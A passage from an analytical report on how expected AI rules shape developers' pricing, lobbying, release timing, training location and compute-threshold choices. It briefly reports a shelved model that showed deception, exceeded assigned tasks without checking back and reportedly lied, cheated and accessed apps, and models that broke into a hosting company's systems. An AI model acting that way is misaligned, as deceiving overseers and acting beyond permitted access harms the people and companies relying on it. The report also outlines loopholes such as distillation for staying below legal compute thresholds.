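Investors could not easily estimate what the suspension had cost. In *Anthropic’s Biggest Competitive Advantage Just Became a Huge Liability*, Duprey (2026) called dependence on government policy a risk that "no prospectus can fully quantify". Weiss Ratings argues that the available revenue figures are too far apart in time to isolate the suspension's effect, and that three days was too short for customers to start relying on the model.

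Anthropic's revenue was $11.6bn in the second quarter, or $127m a day, so losing all of it for 19 days would have cost about $2.4bn. That is a rough upper limit, and the actual loss was probably a small part of it because Anthropic kept selling older models. The longer-term cost could be larger if foreign customers switched to suppliers that the US government cannot cut off.

Investors bought the shares despite the episode. Anthropic sold them at $83 each, above its planned range of $70 to $78, which valued the company at about $1.5tn, up from $965bn in May (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). The offering raised a record $81.3bn (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The price rose another 17% on the first day of trading (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

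Investors could have taken the regulatory risk into account and still paid more than in May. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters. If the government halted all its sales for 19 days every year, the company would lose about 5% of its annual revenue, which investors who expected rapid growth could accept. The price they would have paid without the risk is unknown.

### What share prices can show

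Economists often measure the expected cost of a rule with an event study. They compare a company's share price just after unexpected legal news with the price they would have predicted from the rest of the market. The method suits expected rules well because investors react when a rule becomes more or less likely, before it applies.

Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues used a related method to study Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT. They found that Italian companies more exposed to generative AI had share returns about 9% lower during the ban than less exposed companies. This suggests that investors thought losing access to AI would be expensive for its users. It does not show what they expected the ban to cost OpenAI, which was private. The study also covers a ban already in force, not one that investors only expected.

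California's governor vetoed SB 1047 on Sunday, 29 September 2024, so investors could first react the next day. Shares in Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% to 1.2%, while the S&P 500 rose by about 0.4%. The larger gains are consistent with investors being relieved, but these shares often move by more than 1% on days without important news. The governor had publicly criticised the bill 12 days earlier, so the veto was only partly a surprise.

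An event study of such large companies could hardly have detected the effect anyway. Alphabet was worth about $2tn at the time. If the veto had spared it a $2bn cost that investors considered certain, its shares should have risen by 0.1%, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary daily movements. The $20m rule in the release example would have moved them by 0.001%. Flat share prices therefore show only that investors do not expect an AI law to cost tens of billions, not that they consider it harmless.

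Smaller companies that depend entirely on frontier models would make better subjects for a study. Anthropic is worth about as much as the older large companies but has fewer other businesses to obscure the effect of a rule. However, its shares have traded only since 19 November 2026, which is too short a time to study.

### Meta's staff on buying licences for books

Court records from *Kadrey v. Meta* come closer to showing how people at a developer reason about future law. Thirteen authors sued Meta in California for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Meta argued that this was fair use, an exception in American copyright law. No court had yet decided whether the exception covered AI training.

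Meta's head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100m on book licences, and staff had contacted publishers. But one engineering director warned colleagues that if Meta licensed "one single book", it could no longer rely on its fair-use strategy. Judges assessing fair use consider whether the copying harms the market for the work. If Meta bought licences, authors could argue that a market for training licences existed and that unlicensed copying was destroying it.

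An internal Meta document warned that press reports about the company's use of a pirated library could weaken its position in negotiations with regulators. After employees referred the decision to senior management, Meta used the library anyway.

These messages were written before the legal outcome was known, so they are not explanations made up afterwards. They show that at least one manager thought buying a licence now would threaten a later legal defence, but not that this was why Meta stopped seeking licences. Staff also complained that licensing was slow and expensive, and many publishers did not own the rights Meta needed. The advice of Meta's lawyers would be the best evidence, but most of it is privileged.

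In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, mainly because the authors suing it had presented too little evidence of harm to their sales. He rejected the argument that lost fees for AI training should count as harm, so buying a few licences might not have damaged Meta's defence. He also wrote that developers would often lose such cases if authors brought better evidence.

Betting on future case law can be expensive, as it was for Anthropic. Another California judge held that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors $1.5bn, or roughly $3,000 a book. The total is 15 times the largest sum that Meta's head of generative AI had discussed for licences.

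### Money spent to change the rules

Companies that lobby Congress must report how much they spend on lobbying. Meta reported about $24m in 2024 and $26m in 2025. OpenAI's spending rose from $1.8m to about $3m over the same period, and Anthropic's from $0.7m to about $3.1m. In 2025, Congress was debating whether to override state AI laws, which probably explains part of the increase. The companies also grew quickly and had other interests in Washington, such as government contracts and export policy. Meta's total covers many issues, including children's safety and competition law, and its reports do not show how much it spent on AI.

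These are small sums. Anthropic's $3.1m was about 0.07% of its 2025 revenue. Developers and their investors have put much more into the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, political committees that may raise unlimited amounts but may not coordinate their spending with candidates.

| Group | Position on AI rules | Main donors from the AI industry | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light national rules in place of state laws | Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | $125m raised in 2025, by its own account |
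| Meta's committees | Support for state candidates friendly to the AI industry | Meta | $65m committed by February 2026 |
| Public First Action | Stronger safeguards; no override of state laws without them | Anthropic | $20m from Anthropic in February 2026 |

The Brockmans gave Leading the Future $25m in 2025, and Andreessen Horowitz gave at least as much. In November 2025 the group named its first target, Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member running for Congress. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, which the governor had not yet signed. A campaign against one legislator can also discourage others from proposing similar bills, so the group may have hoped to influence laws not yet written.

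The cost of compliance paperwork is too small to explain the donors' $125m. The Future Society estimates that compliance costs €1.4m for a very large model, and $125m would cover that dozens of times over. But if a strict rule would cost the donors' companies $2bn in total, the campaign would pay for itself by cutting the chance of that rule by about six percentage points. Andreessen Horowitz has stakes in many AI companies, so it could lose more than any one developer. The donations suggest that the donors feared rules much more expensive than those in force, although political conviction or a wish for general influence in Washington could also explain them.

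Anthropic's donation is harder to interpret, because it supports rules that would bind Anthropic itself. In October the company was also promoting its own safety bill in Congress, which would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people, according to a Politico report that Lansing cites. Anthropic may want such rules because it believes the technology is dangerous. It may also expect them to cost it less than they cost its competitors, as Sacks alleged, since it already follows many of the practices they would require. But in its prospectus it warns investors that the rules it supports could slow its growth relative to competitors. Companies have to warn about unlikely risks too, so the warning does not show which explanation is right.

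## Have expected rules changed when models are released?

The release date is among the easiest parts of developing and selling a model to change, so if expected rules affect timing at all, release dates should show it. A company may hold a model back from a country until the law there is clearer, or hurry it out before a cut-off date. The evidence on holding back covers hundreds of releases, while the evidence on hurrying comes from a few weeks in the summers of 2025 and 2026.

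### Models that reached Europe late

The best data come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The paper covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI's researchers checked whether each model reached the EU and Britain later than the United States, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

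| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| All releases late or withheld, relative to the US | 11% (about 41) | 7% (about 26) |
| Meta's releases late or withheld | About 26% | About 15% |
| Delay to the top-ranked model of the day | 71 days, on the web only | None |
| Public releases late or withheld, January to May 2026 | None | None |

Of the four companies, Meta delayed or withheld the largest share of its releases in the EU, and it is the only one with a separate figure in GovAI's summary. The other three together must have been below the average. If Meta accounted for a quarter of the releases, for example, the other three would have delayed or withheld about 6% of theirs.

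The 71-day delay was for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which came out in March 2024 and led the Epoch Capabilities Index, a ranking that combines many benchmarks. Europeans could not use it on Anthropic's website until May, but software developers in Europe could build products on it through the programming interface (API) from the first day.

GovAI analysed the causes of 68 cases, and seems to have counted a model twice if it was late in both the EU and Britain. It judged regulation to be the main cause in 56 (82%). In nine it blamed other problems, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready. The researchers call these judgements tentative and add that regulation was not necessarily the only cause in the 56. Public sources also tend to repeat companies' explanations, which are not always reliable.

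Delays to European releases became rarer over time. GovAI suggests this is because the companies grew into commercial businesses with compliance departments and regulators clarified what the law required. No publicly released model reached Europe late in the first five months of 2026, but that is a short period. If the four companies released 40 models in those months, having no delays would still be compatible with an underlying delay rate of up to about 7%. Companies also gave some models only to selected organisations, and American export controls cut off Europeans' access to two Anthropic models in June. GovAI concludes that American national security concerns may now be the greater barrier.

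### Uncertainty about an old law

The main regulatory obstacle was data protection law, above all the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since May 2018 and which Britain kept in similar form after leaving. Because the law was in force throughout the period GovAI studied, most of the delays were reactions to existing regulation, not anticipation effects in the strict sense. But the companies did not know how regulators would apply the law to models trained on personal data.

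Google postponed its Bard chatbot in the EU in 2023 after Ireland's Data Protection Commission raised concerns, according to an article by Oona Lagercrantz for CEPA, a think tank. As in the training-run example, a company in this position can gain by waiting to learn whether the regulator will accept its plans. But here it has already built the model and can sell it elsewhere in the meantime, so it loses only European sales by waiting. If it releases the model and the regulator finds a violation, it could face a fine of up to 4% of worldwide turnover or an order to stop.

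The comparison with Britain suggests that regulators' conduct mattered more than the text of the law. GovAI attributes the higher EU rate to more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification. *AI at Risk in the EU* (Arnal, 2025) similarly blames a complicated system in which national authorities interpret the same regulation differently. Its main example is Meta, which in June 2024 paused plans to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Three months later, Meta announced that it would resume in Britain, but it did not start training in the EU until May 2025.

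Some of this uncertainty remains. Britain's data protection regulator published its expectations of generative AI developers only in October 2026. Jameson writes in *Mind the gap* that these expectations broadly match the EU's guidance but differ on practical details and on what companies must document.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked releases, Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI*. The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months covered by the data, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. The researchers warned that enforcement could create barriers later.

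Anticipation effects, however, would appear in the years before the duties applied. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and by 2023 developers could see that it would probably cover their models. GovAI's data therefore include at least two years in which the Act was an expected rule, and it seems to have held back few models, if any, in that time.

OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for spoken conversation, is a possible exception. Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, lists the AI Act as the law cited for the feature's delay in Europe. The Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, and a model that responds to tone of voice might count as one. OpenAI launched the feature for subscribers outside the EU in September 2024 and in the EU four weeks later. The ban did not apply until February 2025, so the delay could be a small effect of anticipating it.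 But OpenAI also initially left out Britain and Switzerland, where the AI Act does not apply.

The Act did little to delay releases, which is unsurprising because its grace period gave developers a reason to release models sooner. GovAI measured only how much later models were released in Europe than in the United States, so it could not detect whether a company had launched earlier worldwide.

### Were the delays a form of lobbying?

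When a company tells Europeans they cannot have a product because of a law, it gives them a reason to want the law changed. According to CEPA, many European policymakers believed American technology companies were delaying products to make a political point, while the companies said they were being prudent. Apple withheld its Apple Intelligence features, citing the Digital Markets Act, which could require it to let rival products work with them. Meta withheld a Llama model and called European regulation unpredictable. Bill Echikson, a technology policy researcher interviewed in *Innovation Gap* (Burke, 2025), thought uncertainty about fines was the main reason for the delays, but that the companies might also be protesting against overregulation.

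From January to May 2026, Parliament and the Council were negotiating the Digital Omnibus, which postponed parts of the AI Act. A companion proposal to relax data rules for AI was also under discussion. If companies were withholding models to influence legislation, they should have done so most while these decisions were being made, but GovAI found no delayed public releases in those months. The companies may have felt less need to apply pressure because the EU was already moving in their direction, but the timing is still evidence against the claim that they withheld models to influence legislation.

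The pattern of delays also fits legal caution better than an attempt to provoke a public outcry. GovAI found greater barriers for models that handle images, audio or live video than for text models, and recordings of faces and voices raise privacy problems. Anthropic kept Claude 3 Opus off its European website but sold access to businesses, which take on much of the responsibility for their own users' data. A company seeking an outcry might also have withheld the model only from consumers, since they are the ones who would complain. But it would have had little reason to withhold products from Britain, where users have no vote on EU law. OpenAI's video generator Sora was unavailable in both Britain and the EU in January 2025, when Burke wrote about it.

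Meta fits the charge best. It had the highest rate of delays, and in September 2024 it drafted an open letter, signed by more than 50 companies, that asked the EU to modernise the GDPR. But Meta also had more to fear from data protection law than other developers did, because it wanted to train on posts from its own social networks and Irish regulators had fined it €1.2bn in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Legal caution and lobbying could both have motivated the delays, and a company that delays a product for legal reasons can still use the delay in its campaigns.

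Withholding a product is an expensive way to lobby because the company loses sales and may lose customers to competitors, who would also benefit from any change in the law. Most of the delayed products eventually arrived, including Apple Intelligence and Advanced Voice Mode. Věra Jourová, the EU commissioner who had led work on the GDPR, told CEPA that companies might launch in the EU "one, two months, half a year later" than elsewhere, and considered this acceptable if it made products better for people.

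Legal caution therefore probably explains most of the delays, although political motives remain possible in particular cases. John Lidiard, one of the GovAI researchers, says in Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that policymakers should take possible delays into account when they design and apply AI rules.

### Did developers hurry before 2 August 2025?

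If developers valued the two-year grace period for models released before 2 August 2025, they should have released more models in July and fewer in August. The table lists the main models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI released in the four weeks on either side of that date.

| Release date | Model | Developer | Days from the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | Grok 4 | xAI | 24 before |
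| 22 July | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, final version | Google | 11 before |
| 1 August | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Google | 1 before |
| 5 August | gpt-oss, two open-weight models | OpenAI | 3 after |
| 5 August | Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 3 after |
| 7 August | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 5 after |
| 26 August | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Google | 24 after |
| 28 August | Grok Code Fast 1 | xAI | 26 after |

Three releases came before the cut-off and five after it, the opposite of what we would see if releases had bunched before the cut-off. Google released Deep Think one day before the cut-off, but the model would probably have kept the extra time even if it had come out later, because it was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already on sale, and the Commission defines a model broadly. The same may be true of Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic presented as an upgrade to Claude Opus 4.

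OpenAI's open-weight models are the most informative case. The company had planned to release its open-weight model in the week of 14 July, nearly three weeks before the cut-off. On 12 July its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release for more safety tests without setting a new date. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* notes that this was the second postponement that summer. According to OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025), Altman explained that nobody can take weights back once they are public. OpenAI thus let an almost finished model miss a known deadline by three days, and released GPT-5 two days after that.

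OpenAI gave up very little by missing the deadline. The Future Society estimates the compliance bill at €1.4m. At a 10% discount rate, postponing it by two years would save about €240,000, and retiring the model within those two years would save all of it. Neither sum would justify moving a major launch by even a day. Duties that are not enforced cost even less. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running list of the training-data summaries the Act requires, includes gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4.1 among 46 models for which the lab could not find a summary. The lab evidently regards Opus 4.1 as a new model.

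Eight releases are also too few to detect anything but an extreme rush to release before the cut-off. If releases were otherwise equally likely to fall before or after it, at least seven of the eight would have to come before it for the result to be significant at the 5% level. If the cut-off had made developers twice as likely to release before it as after it, the test would detect this only about one time in five.

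The result also depends on which models are included. Adding the best-known Chinese releases of those weeks would make the count six on each side, because Moonshot's Kimi K2, an update of Alibaba's Qwen3 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 came out in July and DeepSeek-V3.1 in August. The AI Act probably had little to do with those July dates. China's largest AI conference opened in Shanghai on 26 July, and when enforcement of the European rules began a year later, the AI Accountability Lab found a training-data summary from only one Chinese company.

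There is no sign that developers rushed to beat the cut-off, and OpenAI clearly did not do so with the models it released that week. This is weak evidence about what developers would do if a deadline were worth $2bn to them.

### What happened when enforcement began?

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but releasing a model just before that date brought no exemption. Developers of models released since August 2025 already had to comply, and the Commission could now act against any of them. The only benefit for older products was the four-month grace period for marking AI-generated content. Developers therefore had much more reason to finish their compliance paperwork quickly than to release models early.

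The number of published training-data summaries rose sharply around the enforcement date. Maynard, a blogger who compares these documents, had collected entries for 11 models by July 2026. The AI Accountability Lab found 39 summaries in the first week of August, and its running list later reached 80. The two sources searched differently, and Maynard describes the July figure as a snapshot, so part of the increase reflects more thorough searching. But the late-July dates on OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 suggest that enforcement also affected when companies published.

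Release dates show no similar rush. Google released a small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, on 21 July, but OpenAI did not release GPT-6 Astra until 3 September, a month after enforcement began. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. Two releases are too few to establish a pattern across the industry.

Astra's timing might suggest the opposite effect. On 7 August, five days after the Commission gained its powers, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. It expanded its tests and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI announced a pause in some model work.

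Safety concerns explain OpenAI's handling of Astra better than European enforcement does. In July, OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI considered it more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that were. OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards for a model at the critical level. The company also restricted its own staff's use of Astra, although most of the AI Act's duties for models begin only when a developer places one on the EU market.

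An expected American rule may have added some pressure on OpenAI. After the Hugging Face attack, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. OpenAI's new monitoring of Astra, which covered training and evaluation as well as use, would have looked good to legislators considering such a bill. But Anthropic faced the same bill and the same European regulator, and it insisted that month that its safeguards were strong enough that it did not need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) adds that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Astra's test results therefore seem a better explanation for why only OpenAI paused than the laws and bills both companies faced.

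### GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that OpenAI shelved

Within weeks OpenAI had to make a similar decision about Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception. The model would also go beyond its assigned tasks without checking back for instructions, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Jain said OpenAI wanted its models to be safe when used inside the company as well as by customers.

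No known rule explains why OpenAI abandoned the release. It did so in every country, including those without strict laws, and cited the model's behaviour in tests. No rule had a cut-off date close enough to make October a bad month to launch.

Existing law could still have had some influence. California's SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer that does not follow its own published safety framework, and the AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks. OpenAI may also have remembered that the American government forced Anthropic to take two models offline in June. OpenAI mentioned none of this publicly, and determining whether any of it mattered would require internal documents.

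Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also cost OpenAI less than it might seem, because the company gave up only what the model would have earned beyond its other new models. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, points out that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two other GPT-6 models the week before.

GovAI's method would not count GPT-6.1 Astra as delayed in Europe, because Americans did not get the model either. It would also miss cases where a developer delayed a model worldwide because of a European law.

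## Do developers relocate, resize or withhold models to stay outside a rule?

A developer can try to stay outside a rule by training the model in another country, keeping the training run below a compute threshold, or using the model internally and never releasing it. Whether each option works depends on what triggers the rule, which could be a sale, the copying of training data, an amount of computation, or use of the model by the developer's own staff.

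### Training in one country and selling in another

According to the European Commission, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on where a developer offers a model, whether through an API, a download or a product that contains it. A developer that moves a training run from Ireland to Texas still has to write the same documents and run the same evaluations unless it gives up its European customers. The developer also keeps its duties if a customer builds the model into a product for Europe, unless the developer has explicitly excluded the EU market, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

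The Act also covers foreign providers of finished AI systems if people use the systems' output in the EU. The law firm Slaughter and May points out that a single piece of AI-generated content, made in the United States and shared on social media in Europe, could bring the system's provider under the Act. The Commission has written that incidental or unauthorised use should not be enough on its own, but the firm finds it unclear what a provider must do to benefit from this.

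Copyright law is easier to avoid by moving training abroad, because it governs the act of copying and each country's law generally covers only copying within its borders. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), the photo agency Getty sued Stability, a London company, in the English High Court for copying millions of its photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability had trained the model on Amazon's computers in the United States. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain.

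Getty also argued that the finished model was an illegal import. British law forbids importing an article that would have infringed copyright if someone had made it in Britain. The judge accepted that an "article" could be intangible, such as a model, but held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its weights do not store the photographs. Getty took this point to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* explains. If Getty wins, training a model abroad will protect a company much less when it offers that model in Britain.

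Other courts may hold a developer liable for what a model contains or produces, even if the copying took place abroad. A week after the English judgment, a Munich court held that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models counted as copies. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has since suggested that Google could be liable when answers from its Gemini model infringe copyright. If the court agrees, training a model outside the EU will not protect a developer from this liability, because the infringement would lie in the answer.

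Japan is the most obvious place for developers to train models if they want to avoid copyright claims. Since 2019, its Copyright Act has allowed companies to copy works for data analysis without permission, even for profit, provided that the purpose is not to enjoy the works themselves and the copying does not unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Yet no frontier developer is known to have moved a training run to Japan for this reason. American developers kept training mostly in the United States, where courts are still deciding how far fair use extends. They either expected to win in court or valued American chips and power more than legal safety in Japan.

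EU legislators tried to make it pointless for developers to train models abroad to avoid EU copyright rules. The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for owners who opt out of data mining. Recital 106, a paragraph of the preamble, adds that this requirement applies wherever the training took place, so that no provider gains an advantage in Europe from laxer rules elsewhere. It is uncertain whether this will work, because a recital has limited legal force. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites case law showing that EU courts use recitals to interpret a law but do not let them override its articles. A developer could therefore adopt the required policy and still argue that EU copyright law does not apply to copies it made outside the EU. In August 2026 the Commission questioned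 more than 30 AI companies about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

### Threats to leave Europe and California

In May 2023 Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. He objected to a draft that might have classified ChatGPT and GPT-4 as high-risk. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI announced an office in Dublin that September, and in 2025 it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

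The final Act did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves, so OpenAI never had to comply with the rule it had threatened to leave over. The threat may have helped change the draft, but the French and German governments also lobbied against strict rules for these models.

Leaving the EU would have cost far more than complying. Suppose a developer has $20bn in annual revenue, earns a fifth of it in the EU and has a 40% gross margin. Withdrawing would cost it $1.6bn a year in gross profit, while The Future Society estimated that complying with the strictest draft would cost €1.4m. Only a rule that blocked the product, or forced the company to rebuild it, could make leaving worthwhile.

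Opponents of SB 1047 gave similar warnings in 2024. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the bill would cover any company doing business in the state, wherever it was headquartered. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had asked for changes to the bill, dismissed talk of moving headquarters as "theater".

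The governor vetoed SB 1047, so no company had to carry out a threat. No frontier developer is known to have left California because of SB 53, the bill's successor, but that law is much milder, so this is little evidence of what companies would have done under SB 1047.

Governments can take the possibility of a move seriously even when a developer has not publicly threatened one, as OpenAI's restructuring shows. In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the company's plan to restructure. OpenAI denied planning to leave. The state's attorney general accepted the plan in October, and the concessions he announced included OpenAI's commitment to stay in California.

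Companies sometimes withdraw a regulated product when they lose little by doing so. After Canada passed a law requiring large platforms to pay publishers for news, Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram there in August 2023. Google, for which news matters more, agreed to pay C$100m a year and kept showing it. Meta kept its Canadian users and advertisers, so it lost far less than a company that leaves a country. Frontier developers have done much the same in Europe, where they held back particular models and features but kept selling the rest.

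Some developers instead change their product everywhere to satisfy one jurisdiction. The law firm Slaughter and May cites Anthropic, which announced a technique for marking its models' text as AI-generated after the AI Act required such marks. The law firm expects more such changes where companies can tolerate them.

### Why data centres are where they are

Power, speed and tax explain most choices of data centre location better than jurisdiction shopping does, although many of the largest centres are in states with few AI laws. xAI put its first large cluster in a disused factory in Memphis, Tennessee, and ran gas turbines there before the grid could supply enough electricity. For Meta's site in Louisiana, the local utility planned three new gas plants, and the state offered an exemption from sales tax.

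State sales-tax exemptions are worth far more to a developer than escaping a disclosure law. A company that buys $10bn of chips and other equipment saves $600m if a state waives a 6% sales tax. The maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53 is $1m, and a Californian developer would still be subject to that law if it built its data centre in Texas. In November 2025 Anthropic announced data centres in Texas and New York, although New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act and the governor had yet to decide on it. A company trying to avoid states with frontier AI laws would hardly have chosen New York then. Rules on data centres themselves, such as local moratoriums, are a much stronger reason to build elsewhere.

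The clearest known cases of developers moving training because of a rule involve American chip controls, which depend on place. The controls restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but in 2025 Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries. The Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March with 60 hard drives of training data, and had used rented servers with Nvidia chips to build a model. In November the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asia. These developers were responding to a rule already in force that had left them short of chips at home, and a disclosure duty puts no comparable pressure on a company to move.

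### Staying below a compute threshold

A developer can also try to keep a model's training compute below the thresholds of 10²⁵ operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in California and New York. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) placed the frontier models of that time between these two figures.

Frontier developers have since trained models far above the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The cluster of 100,000 chips that would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁶ operations would pass 10²⁵ in less than three days. A company cannot keep its best model below that threshold and stay at the frontier, so avoiding the threshold is realistic mainly for smaller models and for companies behind the frontier.

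*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) warns that several techniques raise a model's capabilities while saving training computation, which could keep it below a legal threshold. For example, a developer might let a smaller model use more computation on each answer. That computation does not count towards the thresholds, but the developer pays for it every time a customer asks a question. If the smaller model needed three times as much computation per answer to match a larger one, a company that would have spent $1bn a year on serving customers would spend $3bn. The extra $2bn would far exceed the few million saved in compliance costs.

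Shifting computation from pretraining to later stages is less useful for avoiding a rule, at least in California, because SB 53 counts both. A company that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning would exceed the law's threshold of 10²⁶. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it called that threshold "an acceptable starting point" but warned that powerful models could still fall below it (Anthropic (2025)).

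A more serious gap is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher". Slaughter and May note that under the Commission's guidelines, the computation used to train the teacher does not count towards the student's total. A company could train a teacher with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, use another 8 × 10²⁴ to distil it into a student, and sell only the student. The student might have many of the teacher's abilities and still fall below the European threshold.

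The EU's one-third test for companies that modify another developer's model leaves a similar gap. If training the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three unrelated companies could in turn each add 9 × 10²⁴, nearly doubling the total without any of them crossing the one-third line. Each would gain little by staying under the line, though, because the Commission generally asks a company that crosses it to document only its own changes.

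The European Commission can also apply the heavier duties to a model that stays below the threshold. It can designate the model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, or it can change the threshold. A developer whose model is above it can try to avoid those duties by arguing that the model is not that capable, but it must still notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold.

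### Is there a cluster of models just below the threshold?

If developers were avoiding thresholds, there should be unusually many models just below them. Economists have found this pattern among French firms. French labour law adds a range of duties once a firm has 50 employees, and noticeably more firms than expected have 49. No published study appears to have run the same test on AI models.

Some developers publish enough detail about their models for a rough check. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, training takes about six operations per parameter the model uses. Multiplying the published token and parameter counts by six gives the estimates below, which leave out fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

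| Model | Developer | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 405bn | 15.6tn | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 380% |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 22bn | 36tn | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 37bn | 14.8tn | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 32bn | 15.5tn | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 17bn | 22tn | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 22% |

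Four of these models are far enough below the European threshold that their developers could have trained them at least twice as long without crossing it, so the threshold was probably not why they stopped. All four use only a small part of their parameters for each token, which reduces the computation needed to train and run them. The Chinese companies also had limited access to chips. Meta was also training Behemoth, a much larger relative of Maverick. Based on its published figures, Behemoth would have needed about 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

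Five models are too few to show whether models cluster just below the threshold, and the larger databases are too imprecise to test it. Epoch AI estimates training computation for hundreds of models, but even the estimates it calls confident can be wrong by a factor of about three in either direction. A model that used 9 × 10²⁴ operations could be listed anywhere from 3 × 10²⁴ to 2.7 × 10²⁵, and errors that large would hide any cluster. The Commission is better placed to look for one because it can demand each developer's own figures.

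Developers can also make a training run smaller for purely technical reasons. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, because the company was gaining more from additional reinforcement learning than from a bigger base model. An analyst who knew only the two totals might have suspected that OpenAI was responding to regulation.

Few developers with enough chips seem to have avoided the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, judging by the number of models above it. Only a handful exceeded it when EU negotiators agreed on the figure in December 2023. By April 2025 about 30 publicly available models did, and two exceeded 10²⁶, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). Most of those 30 therefore crossed a threshold that their developers could anticipate. The paper forecasts about 165 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028,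 with a 90% interval of 103 to 306, and about 81 above 10²⁶. These forecasts extrapolate from past trends, so they would not capture any later shift towards avoidance.

### Keeping a model inside the company

A duty triggered by release, such as SB 53's transparency report, gives a developer some reason not to release a model. The company gives up sales, but it can still use the model to write code and do research, and the model may be more valuable for those uses than its compliance costs suggest.

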